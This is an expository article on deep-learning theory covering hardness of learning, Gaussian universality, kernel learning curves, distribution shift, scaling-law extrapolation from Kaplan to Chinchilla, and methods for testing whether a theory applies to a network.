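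If w is at a distance of 1 from w\* and much further from −w\*, this difference is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. An average over n examples has a random error of roughly 1/√n, so detecting the difference would take about 10¹⁷ examples. At a distance of 2, it would take more than 10⁶⁸. The difficulty is that the loss is flat almost everywhere except near w\* and −w\*. These are its only minima and both are perfect solutions, so there are no bad local minima. Shamir proves that the gradient contains almost no information about w\* for any model, so a bigger or different network doesn't help.

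Other learning methods also have this problem, not only gradient methods. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some three-layer networks are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) shows that even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn on some low-dimensional surfaces, or manifolds. It therefore isn't enough to assume that real data lie near a manifold, although people often explain the success of deep learning this way.

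These theorems rule out guarantees for whole classes of problems, but they do not show that any practical task is hard. Some also depend on rather special targets. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) notes that earlier hardness results for particular input distributions do not hold when the weights are non-degenerate or when the problem is slightly perturbed at random. Shamir concludes that explaining why gradient methods work will require assumptions about the inputs and the target together.

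### A billion examples, or a few thousand?

Even with assumptions about both, a theoretical limit can depend on a detail of the training procedure. A single-index target has the form f(w\*·x), where w\* has length 1, so it depends on the input x only through one direction. Such targets are very hard to learn when f is periodic. For other functions f, the difficulty depends on how f correlates with the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other if z is a standard Gaussian variable. The information exponent k of f is the lowest degree of a Hermite polynomial that f is correlated with. It is 1 for z³, which is correlated with z, 2 for z², and 4 for z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

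Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath (2021) analyzed SGD that uses each example for one step and then discards it. With Gaussian inputs, finding the direction takes on the order of d examples for k = 1, d·ln d for k = 2, and d^(k−1) for k above 2. For d = 1,000 and k = 4, that is about 10⁹ examples.

A rough calculation gives the same exponent. Let m be the overlap between the current direction and w\*. It starts at about 1/√d, since two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. On average, a step with learning rate η increases m by about η·m^(k−1). But each step also adds noise in all d directions, which reduces the overlap by about η²·d·m. For m to grow, η must be below about m^(k−2)/d, which is d^(−k/2) at the start. The number of steps needed to double m is then

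m / (η·m^(k−1)) ≈ d^((k−2)/2) · d^(k/2) = d^(k−1)

For d = 1,000 and k = 4, m starts at 0.03 and the learning rate can be at most about 10⁻⁶. Each step then increases m by only 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

In 2024, Yatin Dandi and colleagues showed that reusing batches removes this limit for many targets. The same year, Jason Lee and colleagues proved that, for any polynomial f, a version of SGD that reuses batches needs only about d examples, up to powers of ln d and a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. These factors can be large. At d = 1,000, ln d is about 7, so three factors of ln d would multiply the number of examples by about 330, which is still far less than the factor of a million between 10³ and 10⁹.

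The second step matters because the first has already changed the network's output on the same example by an amount proportional to its label y. The second gradient therefore contains terms such as y², while the first contains only y. If f is z⁴ − 6z² + 3, then f² is correlated with z² − 1, so squaring the labels lowers the exponent from 4 to 2.

Batch reuse violates the assumption that every step uses a fresh example. The theorem about single-pass SGD remains true, but the 10⁹ figure applies to that procedure and is not a property of the target. Image classifiers usually train on the same pictures many times, so the limit would not have applied to them even if their inputs had been Gaussian.

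### Can random data stand in for real data?

Real inputs are not Gaussian, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Theorists often replace the real inputs, or the features a model computes from them, with Gaussian random numbers that have the same means and covariances. If the replacement leaves the training and test errors unchanged, they call this Gaussian universality. Such universality is plausible because a linear model adds up many features, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many weakly dependent terms is roughly Gaussian, even if the terms are not.

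In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) study when a single Gaussian can replace the data for linear models whose inputs form several clusters, as images of different digits do. Their formulas, derived with a non-rigorous method from physics, imply that a single Gaussian gives the right errors if the clusters have the same covariance and the target is unrelated to the cluster centers. In that case, unregularized linear regression with α examples per input dimension and label noise of variance Δ has training error Δ(α − 1)/α and test error Δα/(α − 1). With two examples per dimension and Δ = 1, these are 0.5 and 2.

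The theory was tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. When the images were first passed through a layer of random features, the training and test errors both matched the Gaussian predictions. With the raw CIFAR-10 images, the training error still matched but the test error clearly did not, probably because the clusters have different covariances.

These tests avoid the most important difficulty, because Pesce and colleagues replaced the real labels with the output of a random linear function, which has almost nothing to do with the clusters. Real labels are usually related to the clusters, since the label "7" largely determines which cluster an image belongs to. Their formulas show that the single Gaussian fails when there is such a relationship. Suppose there are two clusters, with centers one standard deviation on either side of zero, and the target varies exactly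 along the line between them. With 1.2 examples per dimension, a ridge penalty of 0.7 and no label noise, the test error is 11% below the Gaussian prediction. With centers three standard deviations from zero, it is 67% below. They write that even a small correlation between the target and the centers breaks universality, but the discrepancy is proportional to the square of the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.1 it is below 1% in both cases.

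For squared error, the formula for data in two clusters is the same as for a single Gaussian whose covariance includes the spread between the clusters. For other losses, a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data may not give the right error, because the error depends on the whole distribution of the model's output.

*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) studies classification when each input is a combination of independent factors, a few of which are related to the label. Replacing the data with Gaussian data that has the same mean and covariance in each class gives the right errors if these few factors are Gaussian within each class. The other factors can have almost any distribution.

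A single factor shows why this matters. Suppose it equals the label (+1 or −1) times 1.1, plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and we predict the label from its sign. With Gaussian noise, the error is 13.6%. If the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the error is zero, because the noise is never large enough to change the sign. Reducing 1.1 to 0.9 raises the error to 18.4% with Gaussian noise and to 50% with ±1 noise.

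Modeling each class or cluster as a separate Gaussian extends the range of this approach. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) reports that such mixtures predict the results for random features and images from a generative network. Mai and Liao object that nobody can use the data distribution to check the main condition behind this result.

Gaussian universality can also fail when the inputs are Gaussian. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, study models that fit a linear function to random nonlinear features of Gaussian inputs. Earlier theorems proved universality for these models when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion to the input dimension d. Wen and colleagues let both grow as d² instead. The model then has enough data to learn a quadratic function of the input's component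 z along a single direction, such as (z² − 1)/√2. This function has mean 0 and variance 1 but is positive only 32% of the time, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance is positive half the time.

In one comparison, the Gaussian theory made identical predictions for two targets, one that depends on a single direction and one spread over all directions. For the spread-out target, the theory was correct with every combination of losses tested. For the single-direction target, it was correct only when the training and test losses were both squared errors. One remedy is to keep the few important directions as they are and replace only the remaining features with Gaussian ones. This has been proven to give the right errors for a large class of targets.

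The Gaussian theory's validity depends on how the number of examples grows with d, a condition that is easy to overlook. Tests that only used a number of examples proportional to d would not have revealed this failure.

### Predicting a learning curve from the data

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) predicts how the test error of kernel regression falls as the number of examples grows, using real images with their real labels. The method needs two measurements: the covariance matrix of the inputs and a decomposition of the target into Hermite polynomials.

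Earlier theory had reduced the problem to finding the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, the patterns that the kernel learns independently of each other. A pattern with a larger eigenvalue takes fewer examples to learn. Karkada and colleagues propose that the patterns are approximately products of Hermite polynomials, one for each principal direction of the data, with eigenvalues

λ = c × (product of the variances of the directions, each repeated as often as its degree)

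where c depends only on the kernel and the total degree. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, c falls by a factor of σ² with each degree. Take σ = 2 and two directions with variances of 0.5 and 0.1. Relative to the constant pattern, the eigenvalues are 0.125 and 0.025 for the linear patterns, 0.016 for the quadratic pattern in the first direction, and 0.003 for the product of the two directions. The kernel should therefore learn the quadratic pattern in the strong direction with only somewhat more data than the linear pattern in the weak one.

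They prove this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. For real images it is a conjecture, which they tested on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The predicted learning curves were close to the measured ones on tasks such as telling vehicles from animals. They also identify three conditions and show what happens when each one fails:

| Condition | How to check it | Effect of violating it |
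|---|---|---|
| The kernel is wide compared with the data | for a Gaussian kernel, the largest variance divided by σ² is far below 1 | the predicted patterns become wrong, especially those of high degree |
| The inputs have similar lengths | the effective dimension is at least about 20 for the Laplace kernel | agreement gets worse for the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK, but not for the Gaussian kernel |
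| The data are "Gaussian enough" | the distributions of individual coordinates look Gaussian | agreement gets worse from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tables of data |

Users can calculate the control parameters for the first two conditions in advance. The effective dimension is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. It can be far smaller than the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-5m, it is about 9, although each image has 3,072 values. For Gaussian data with an effective dimension of 20, the squared length of the inputs still varies by about 32%. The third condition has no threshold, so users have to judge it by looking at the data or testing the theory's predictions. Surprisingly, it also implies that the theory works better on complicated images than on simple ones.

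Three features of the experiments limit what they establish. For the Laplace kernel and the NTK, Karkada and colleagues rescaled the images to raise their effective dimension, which brought the data closer to the theory's assumptions. They used 80,000 labeled examples to decompose each target, so the method is more useful for explaining a learning curve than for reducing the number of labels needed. They also predicted squared error, the measure for which Gaussian theories are most reliable.

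The results may extend beyond kernels. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks in the feature-learning regime on individual Hermite polynomials of CIFAR-5m images. Training time was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so the product pattern in the example above would take about six times as long to learn as the first linear one. This is evidence about the order in which networks learn artificial targets, but it does not yet give a learning curve for a network trained on real labels.

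### When the new data come from somewhere else

All these results assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Lavie and colleagues make this part of the definition of generalization. In practice the distribution often changes, and a small change in the mix of inputs can have a large effect.

Suppose 1% of a driving system's training images show night scenes, and its error is 50% at night and 0.5% by day. Its error on 10,000 held-out images from the same distribution is about 1.0%. If half the images in use show night scenes, its error there is about 25%, even though the held-out estimate was accurate for the training distribution.

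A guarantee for the new distribution requires a limit on how much can change. The simplest assumption is that the right answer for each input stays the same and that no kind of input is more than W times as common in use as in training. The error in use is then at most W times the error on the training distribution. In the example W is 50, so the bound is 50%. Giving each held-out night image 50 times its original weight and each day image about half produces a better estimate. But this estimate relies heavily on the 100 or so night images, so the 10,000 test images are only about as informative as 400. If the training distribution contains no night scenes, W is infinite and there is no bound.

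Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010) proved a more general bound:

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + D + λ

Here D measures how well the models in the class can tell the two distributions apart, and users can estimate it from unlabeled inputs. In the example, if two models in the class disagree on exactly the night scenes, D is at least 49 points, so this bound is no better than the first. A large network can distinguish most pairs of datasets almost perfectly, which brings D close to 100 points. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that a single model in the class can have on the two distributions. It is large if, for instance, doctors at a second hospital use different criteria for the same diagnosis. Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new distribution, so users have to assume it is small.

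The same problem affects safety tests. The bound of 0.03% on the failure rate after 10,000 trials without a dangerous output applies only to requests like those in the trials. If some kinds of request are up to 100 times as common in use as in the trials, the bound rises to 3%. Attackers look for requests that the trials did not include, so no finite W is safe to assume for their requests. The no-free-lunch argument applies again here, because many different behaviors are consistent with everything the developers observed. Developers need either to assume something that connects the new requests to the old ones or to test the new ones.

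## How far can scaling laws be extrapolated?

Developers face a similar problem when they plan a large training run, because they have to predict its loss from smaller runs. They usually do this with a scaling law, most often of the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Researchers choose E, A, B, α and β to fit a set of finished runs. No theorem implies the formula, so at first its range of validity is only the range of those runs.

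Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularized this form in 2022, using language models with up to 16 billion weights. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it to data extracted from that study, to correct what they considered minor errors. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list both sets of constants, which imply these losses:

| Fit | 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | No limit on either |
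|---|---|---|---|
| original (α = 0.339, β = 0.285) | 2.53 | 1.92 | 1.69 |
| refitted (α = 0.348, β = 0.366) | 2.53 | 1.97 | 1.82 |

The two fits agree within the range of the data but diverge beyond it. The formula also fails for very small datasets. With a million tokens, the refitted data term alone is 13.3, which is higher than the loss of 10.4 for a model that guesses uniformly among 32,000 possible tokens.

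Developers also use the law to divide a compute budget between weights and data. Training takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs). At the optimal division, the two power-law terms stay in a fixed ratio, so N^α is proportional to D^β, and the optimal N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). This exponent is 0.46 with the original constants and 0.51 with the refitted ones.

### A good fit with the wrong exponent

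In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that optimal model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues later put the exponent at about 0.50. If compute grows a thousandfold, the optimal model becomes 155 times larger by Kaplan's estimate and 32 times larger by Hoffmann's.

Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Under this law, the best model for the 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla would have about 820 billion weights and 120 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 67 billion weights but did better than larger models trained with similar amounts of compute. By the refitted constants, the 820-billion-weight model would have a loss of 2.04 instead of 1.97. A model with a good balance of weights and tokens could reach 2.04 with about 15% of the compute.

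Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found the causes by imitating Kaplan's experiments and changing one thing at a time. They started from Kaplan's unadjusted exponent, 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had reduced to 0.73 by estimating the effect of smaller batches. The changes are cumulative, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate:

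| Change | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| none (Kaplan's method) | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| count the computation in the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| lower the learning rate over each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| tune the batch size and optimizer for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The main errors in Kaplan's fit affect small models much more than large ones. Leaving out the last layer underestimates the computation by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which is longer than the entire best run for some small models. With half a million tokens per batch, small models also took only a few hundred steps. Because these errors shrink as models grow, they change the slope of the fitted line, and its predictions become less accurate the further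 it is extrapolated. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the difference between their exponent and Kaplan's to the learning-rate schedule, but correcting the schedule moved the exponent by only 0.03.

Pearce and Song attribute much of the discrepancy to how the two groups counted weights. Kaplan left out the embedding layers, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. In Hoffmann's models, the total number of weights is close to N + 47,491·N^(1/3), where N is the number outside the embeddings. The embeddings make up 5% of the total when N is a billion but 83% when it is a million. For very small models, the total grows only as N^(1/3), which in effect divides α by three. The optimal exponent becomes β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76 with the refitted constants.

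Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's law over Kaplan's range of sizes and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Kaplan had also left out the embeddings, and his exponent was roughly right for small models counted this way, but people used it for models more than a hundred times larger than his largest.

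The quality of the fit did not reveal the errors in Kaplan's method. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, R² (the share of the variation that the fit explains) was 0.998 or higher with that method and about the same after all the corrections. Extrapolating the loss was a better test, because a power law with a floor predicted later losses well after tuning but poorly before it. Porian and colleagues then trained a model with 901 million weights on a larger budget than any in the fit, and its loss was on the predicted curve.

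### How much tuning does a small model need?

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models can be useful for forecasting, though some researchers concluded the opposite from failures like this one. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. With 4 randomly chosen settings per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate it reliably. With 256, the predictions were accurate.

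Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that 16 tries all miss the good settings is 27% for the smaller model and 0.5% for the larger. Too little tuning therefore makes small models look worse than they are and changes the slope of the fitted line, much as Kaplan's warmup did. Lourie and colleagues also find that the method of counting weights matters little. This is consistent with Pearce and Song, because a formula can predict the loss well under several definitions of N even if the optimal N depends on the definition.

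Good tuning does not remove sampling error, however. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but had very different floors. This affected a comparison of two transformer designs, one with normalization layers before each block (pre-norm) and one with them after (post-norm). Post-norm eventually overtakes pre-norm, at sizes nobody tested, if each design is fitted with its own floor, but pre-norm stays ahead if they share one. The small runs are not enough to determine which prediction is right.

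An error in the exponent also matters more the further one extrapolates. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the resulting uncertainty increases with the logarithm of the extrapolation factor. An error of 0.01 changes the predicted loss above the floor by 2.3% when compute grows tenfold and by 9.6% when it grows 10,000-fold.

### What theory says about the exponents

Theory can show which exponents should stay the same when conditions change. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of scaling.

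In variance-limited scaling, the network has more of a resource, such as width or data, than it needs. For example, the output of a network that is very wide for its dataset differs from the infinite-width output by random fluctuations of about 1/√width. On average, these fluctuations add loss proportional to their square, so the loss from finite width falls as 1/width. By the same reasoning, when a small model has plenty of data, the loss from finite data falls as 1/(dataset size). The exponent is 1 in both cases, whatever the data or the architecture.

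In resolution-limited scaling, the resource is scarce, and more of it lets the network represent finer detail. If D training points fill a d-dimensional region, neighboring points are about D^(−1/d) apart. Interpolating a smooth function between them gives an error proportional to the square of this distance, so the squared-error loss is proportional to D^(−4/d). Halving the loss therefore takes 4 times as much data when d = 8 and about 1,000 times as much when d = 40.

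Both kinds of scaling occur at once, as *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses. The loss falls with the data-dependent exponent in the scarce resource and with an exponent of 1 in the other. If developers widen a network without adding data, width is scarce at first and the loss falls slowly. Once data become scarce, the remaining effect of width shrinks as 1/width, and the loss approaches a level that only more data can lower. An exponent measured on one side of this crossover is wrong on the other. For language models, nobody can predict where the crossover lies, because the right joint limit of width and data is unknown.

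The standard formula cannot represent the crossover, because α is the same for every D. This may be one reason why its accuracy depends on the ratio of tokens to weights. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a formula that couples the two terms, tested both formulas on 112 runs that used more compute than the runs they were fitted to. The average error was 0.60% for the new formula and almost four times as large for the standard one. The standard formula's error was largest, at 3.47%, near the ratios that make the best use of compute.

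Theory rarely predicts the data-dependent exponents in advance, because they depend on properties of the data that are hard to measure. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) measured a data exponent of 0.54 for a chemistry model and inferred that its data have at least about 7.4 dimensions. Because the dimension was calculated from the exponent, this result does not test the theory. Lavie and colleagues point out that the exponent can also depend on preprocessing and on whether the network learns features, and that the power-law form itself may be an artifact of overly constrained fits.

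Some theorists have derived an exponent of 0.5 for the optimal model size in simplified models, and one group conjectured that this exponent is universal. But Porian and colleagues cite an experimental value of 0.35 for fully connected networks.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) claims to give the first theory that predicts scaling exponents for modern language models. The theory uses two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. Its predictions, which use no fitted constants, matched experiments with two architectures on TinyStories (simple children's stories) and WikiText. But the theory applies only when data is the scarce resource, so it can't be used to decide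 how to divide a compute budget.

### Breaks and benchmark scores

An exponent that is correct over one range of compute may change beyond it. Ethan Caballero and colleagues described "broken" scaling laws in 2023, in which the function that fits one part of the curve does not fit the rest. Suppose the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.3 up to 10²¹ FLOPs and 0.1 after that. Runs below 10²¹ FLOPs contain no information about the second exponent, so a forecast based on them would put the loss above the floor at 10²³ FLOPs at about 40% of its true value.

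Breaks are a particular problem for scores on tasks such as answering questions, and users care about these scores more than the loss. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, and each token is right independently with probability p, the score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A steady improvement in p therefore looks like no progress in the score followed by a sudden jump.

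*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, got worse with scale or changed direction. The trends also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean scaling law in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer choices. On a different task, changing the text used to measure the loss changed which of two training datasets looked better.

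These results describe current practice and do not show that such forecasts are impossible. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, 2026) reports predictions of accuracy for budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fit, using models with up to 17 billion weights. The best forecasts of loss extrapolate much further.

### Repeated data

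The usual scaling laws are fitted to training runs that use each token about once. When developers run out of new text and repeat old text, it is unclear how D, the number of training tokens, should count the repeats, because a second pass through the same text improves a model less than new text would. The standard formula also implies that adding weights always helps, although a network much larger than its dataset can overfit.

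Repeating training data can also distort the exponents. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found an exponent of 0.578 for the optimal model size on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to data quality. Porian and colleagues, who got 0.518 on the same dataset with almost no repetition, suspect that DeepSeek repeated the data, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens.

Newer scaling laws account for repeated data. *InfoLaw* (2026) also accounts for text quality, and predicted losses for new data mixtures and larger models with an average error of 0.15%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) extends such a law to groups of models whose predictions are combined, and reports that the law closely matched training runs that were not used to fit it.

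### Forecasts checked against larger runs

Several tests in 2026 compared forecasts of loss with runs that were larger than any in the fit:

| Law | Largest held-out runs | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi (text) | 25 billion weights, 300 times the compute of the fit | 0.2% |
| *Predict before you train* (particle physics) | up to 113 times the compute of the fit | at most 0.66% |
| *InfoLaw* (text, with repetition) | 7 billion weights | at most 0.96% |

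Marin, an open research project, produced the Delphi result. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered its forecast before the largest run, so it could not adjust the law afterwards. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, none above 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, then predicted five new runs.

Measuring error as a percentage of the total loss can make a forecast look better than it is, because much of the loss is a floor that scaling can't remove. With the refitted constants above, a 300-fold increase in compute would lower the loss from about 2.42 to 2.03 for a model of Delphi's final size. An error of 0.2% is about 0.004, or about 1% of that reduction, so the Delphi forecast is still very good.

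These tests show that a law can predict the loss across a 100- to 300-fold increase in compute if the developers keep to one carefully designed recipe, which sets the learning rate for each model size and training length. They provide no direct evidence about much larger runs, since Delphi's largest run used about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute. Marin says that the data are mostly English and that the recipe is for compute-optimal training, whereas many developers train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to use.

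### What to report with a fitted law

A forecaster should state the range of weights, tokens and compute used in the fit, and the ratio of tokens to weights. The forecaster should also report the training recipe, including the data mixture, the number of passes through the data, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, how much tuning each model size received, and how weights and compute were counted. Kaplan's law would have been much less misleading if Kaplan et al. had presented these details as conditions of the law.

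The most informative number is the error on held-out larger runs, preferably extrapolating over the same factor of compute as the intended forecast. Suppose the available runs extend from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs, and the planned run needs 10²³. Fitting the law only to runs up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and predicting those at 10²¹ tests it over the same factor of 100. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* also recommends repeating runs with different random seeds and checking whether the errors show a trend, which would suggest that the slope or the floor is changing. These checks cannot detect a break in the law between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOPs.

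Standard confidence intervals cannot replace this test because they assume that the formula is correct. In a simulation reported in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, 95% intervals contained the true values only 61% of the time at scales beyond those used to fit the formula.

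## How can one test whether a theory applies to a given network?

A scaling law only makes forecasts, so comparing them with larger runs is nearly the only way to test it. A theory derived from assumptions about the network gives testers more to work with, because they can check the assumptions as well as the predictions. A thorough test has five steps:

1. List the theory's hypotheses and note which of them the network meets.
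2. Measure the control parameter on the network itself.
3. Train the network at several sizes and see whether the predicted quantity converges at the predicted rate.
4. Predict something that nobody used to choose or fit the theory.
5. Change a setting that should move the network out of the theory's range, and see whether the theory then fails.

Suppose some developers want to know whether the kernel theory describes how they fine-tune a model. They would list the theory's hypotheses, which include squared loss and very small steps, but they probably use cross-entropy and AdamW. When a hypothesis is unmet, the part of the explanation that depends on it is unproven, though not refuted. Zhao also records the phenomena that each theory leaves out, such as feature learning for lazy training.

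The second step is necessary because a condition such as "the features hardly change" is not quantitative. The developers should measure the quantity that enters the error estimate, which here is the change in the network's derivatives. The distance between the old and new weights is easier to measure, but in the experiments with RoBERTa it shrank a lot while the error barely fell.

Varying the size guards against accidental agreement. One measured value can be close to the theory's by luck, but luck is unlikely to make the gap halve every time the width quadruples, as it should if the gap falls as 1/√width. Testing new predictions guards against theories built to fit known facts. The last step checks that the test could have failed. Shrinking the output scale should take the model out of the lazy regime, so if the linearized version still matched the model just as well, laziness would not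 be the reason for the match.

Deliberately changing a setting can also refute a popular explanation. Weight decay usually improves accuracy, and many people think this is because networks with smaller weights generalize better. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild et al., 2019) tested this with a penalty that pulls the norm of the weights towards a value slightly larger than weight decay produces. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 93.46% accuracy without a penalty, 94.06% with weight decay and 94.86% with the new penalty. The benefit of weight decay is therefore unlikely to come from small weights.

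Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether training can get trapped at a high loss, a question that the experiments on convex bounds and learning-rate schedules left open. They set the weights of a multilayer network so that it reproduced a linear classifier, then trained it on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed at 1.57, whereas training from an ordinary random start reached 0.006. Network losses therefore differ from convex ones in that training can get trapped, even if ordinary starting points avoid this.

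### The refinement test

Numerical analysts often solve an equation on a grid without knowing the exact answer. To estimate the error, they halve the grid spacing twice and compare the two changes in the result. The same arithmetic works for the width of a network. Suppose the loss is 2.40 at a width of 256, 2.32 at 512 and 2.28 at 1,024.

The first doubling lowers the loss by 0.08 and the second by 0.04. If the error is proportional to 1/width^p, each change is 2^p times as large as the next. The ratio here is 2, so p = 1 and the error falls as 1/width. Further doublings would lower the loss by 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and so on, which adds up to 0.04. The limit is therefore 2.24, and the remaining error at a width of 1,024 is 0.04. For any constant ratio r,

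remaining error = last change / (r − 1)

Testing whether the ratio is constant takes a fourth width, because three widths give only one ratio. If the ratio stays at 2, the loss at width 2,048 should be 2.26. If the loss were 2.25 instead, the last change would be 0.03 and the ratio would drop to 1.3.

A ratio that keeps changing means that the error is not a single power of the width over the tested range. The networks may be too narrow for the leading correction to dominate, in which case the ratio should settle at larger widths. Something other than width may have started to limit the loss, such as the amount of data or a learning rate that suits only some of the networks. The error may also fall much more slowly than any power. If it were 1/ln(width), the ratios at these four widths would be 1.25 and 1.22, and they would approach 1 as width increased. Someone with only the first three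 widths would estimate a remaining error of 0.064 at the third, but the true value is 0.144.

Random variation between training runs can also distort the estimate. If the middle loss were 2.33 instead of 2.32, the estimated limit would be 2.16, and if it were 2.31, the limit would be 2.27. Because an error of 0.01 in one measurement can move the result by 0.08, testers need to average over several random seeds.

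Convergence also doesn't show that the limit is the one the theory describes. The two can differ, as with Norton's ellipsoids and the infinite cylinder, so one has to compare 2.24 with the theory's value. Sometimes the direction of the change is enough to reveal a problem. Goldblum and colleagues found that the trends kernel theory predicts may hold for some fully connected and basic convolutional networks but reverse for ResNets. They traced the reversal to the combination of normalization layers and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

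### Forty measures and thousands of networks

A measure that works on a few models may fail on others, so testing a theory on one network at a time has limits. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues did the first large study that tested measures across many networks. They chose seven hyperparameters, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate, gave each three values, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped training every network at the same loss, because otherwise the training loss alone would have helped to predict the generalization gap. With repetitions and a second dataset, they trained over 10,000 networks.

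They then computed more than 40 measures of complexity for these networks and checked whether networks with higher values had larger gaps. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1, and random ranking scores about 0.

| Measure | All pairs | One hyperparameter at a time |
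|---|---|---|
| bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| depth and nothing else | 0.362 | 0.11 |
| path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| the true gap plus a random error of about 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order and did badly for every hyperparameter. Sharpness measures did best overall.

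The row for depth shows how an overall correlation can mislead. It describes a hypothetical measure that ranks networks only by their number of layers and orders networks of equal depth at random. This measure scores almost as well as the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. Depth strongly affects the gap in this collection of networks, so any measure that tracks depth scores well. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one hyperparameter and averaged the results over all seven hyperparameters, which clearly separates the two measures.

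### The worst case instead of the average

The second score is still an average, so it may not show where a measure fails. Suppose one measure is always right in 90% of settings and always wrong in the other 10%, while another makes random mistakes in 10% of comparisons in every setting. Both are wrong 10% of the time on average, but anyone who uses the first measure in one of the bad settings will be wrong every time.

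Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) judged each of 24 generalization measures by the pair of hyperparameter settings where it performed worst. The settings in a pair differed in one respect, such as two layers versus three, and they trained ten networks with each setting. For every measure, they found at least one pair where it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization error.

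Some measures are still better than others, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat this result as a starting point for finding out where each one fails. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some norm-based bounds failed for very small networks, such as those with two layers of eight units. A flatness-based measure did well when depth increased from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted considerably.

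They also discarded comparisons in which the two gaps differed by less than the random variation between runs. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths remained, because changing the width had little effect on these large networks. An average over all 4,000 would mostly have scored predictions of random differences, which Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out.

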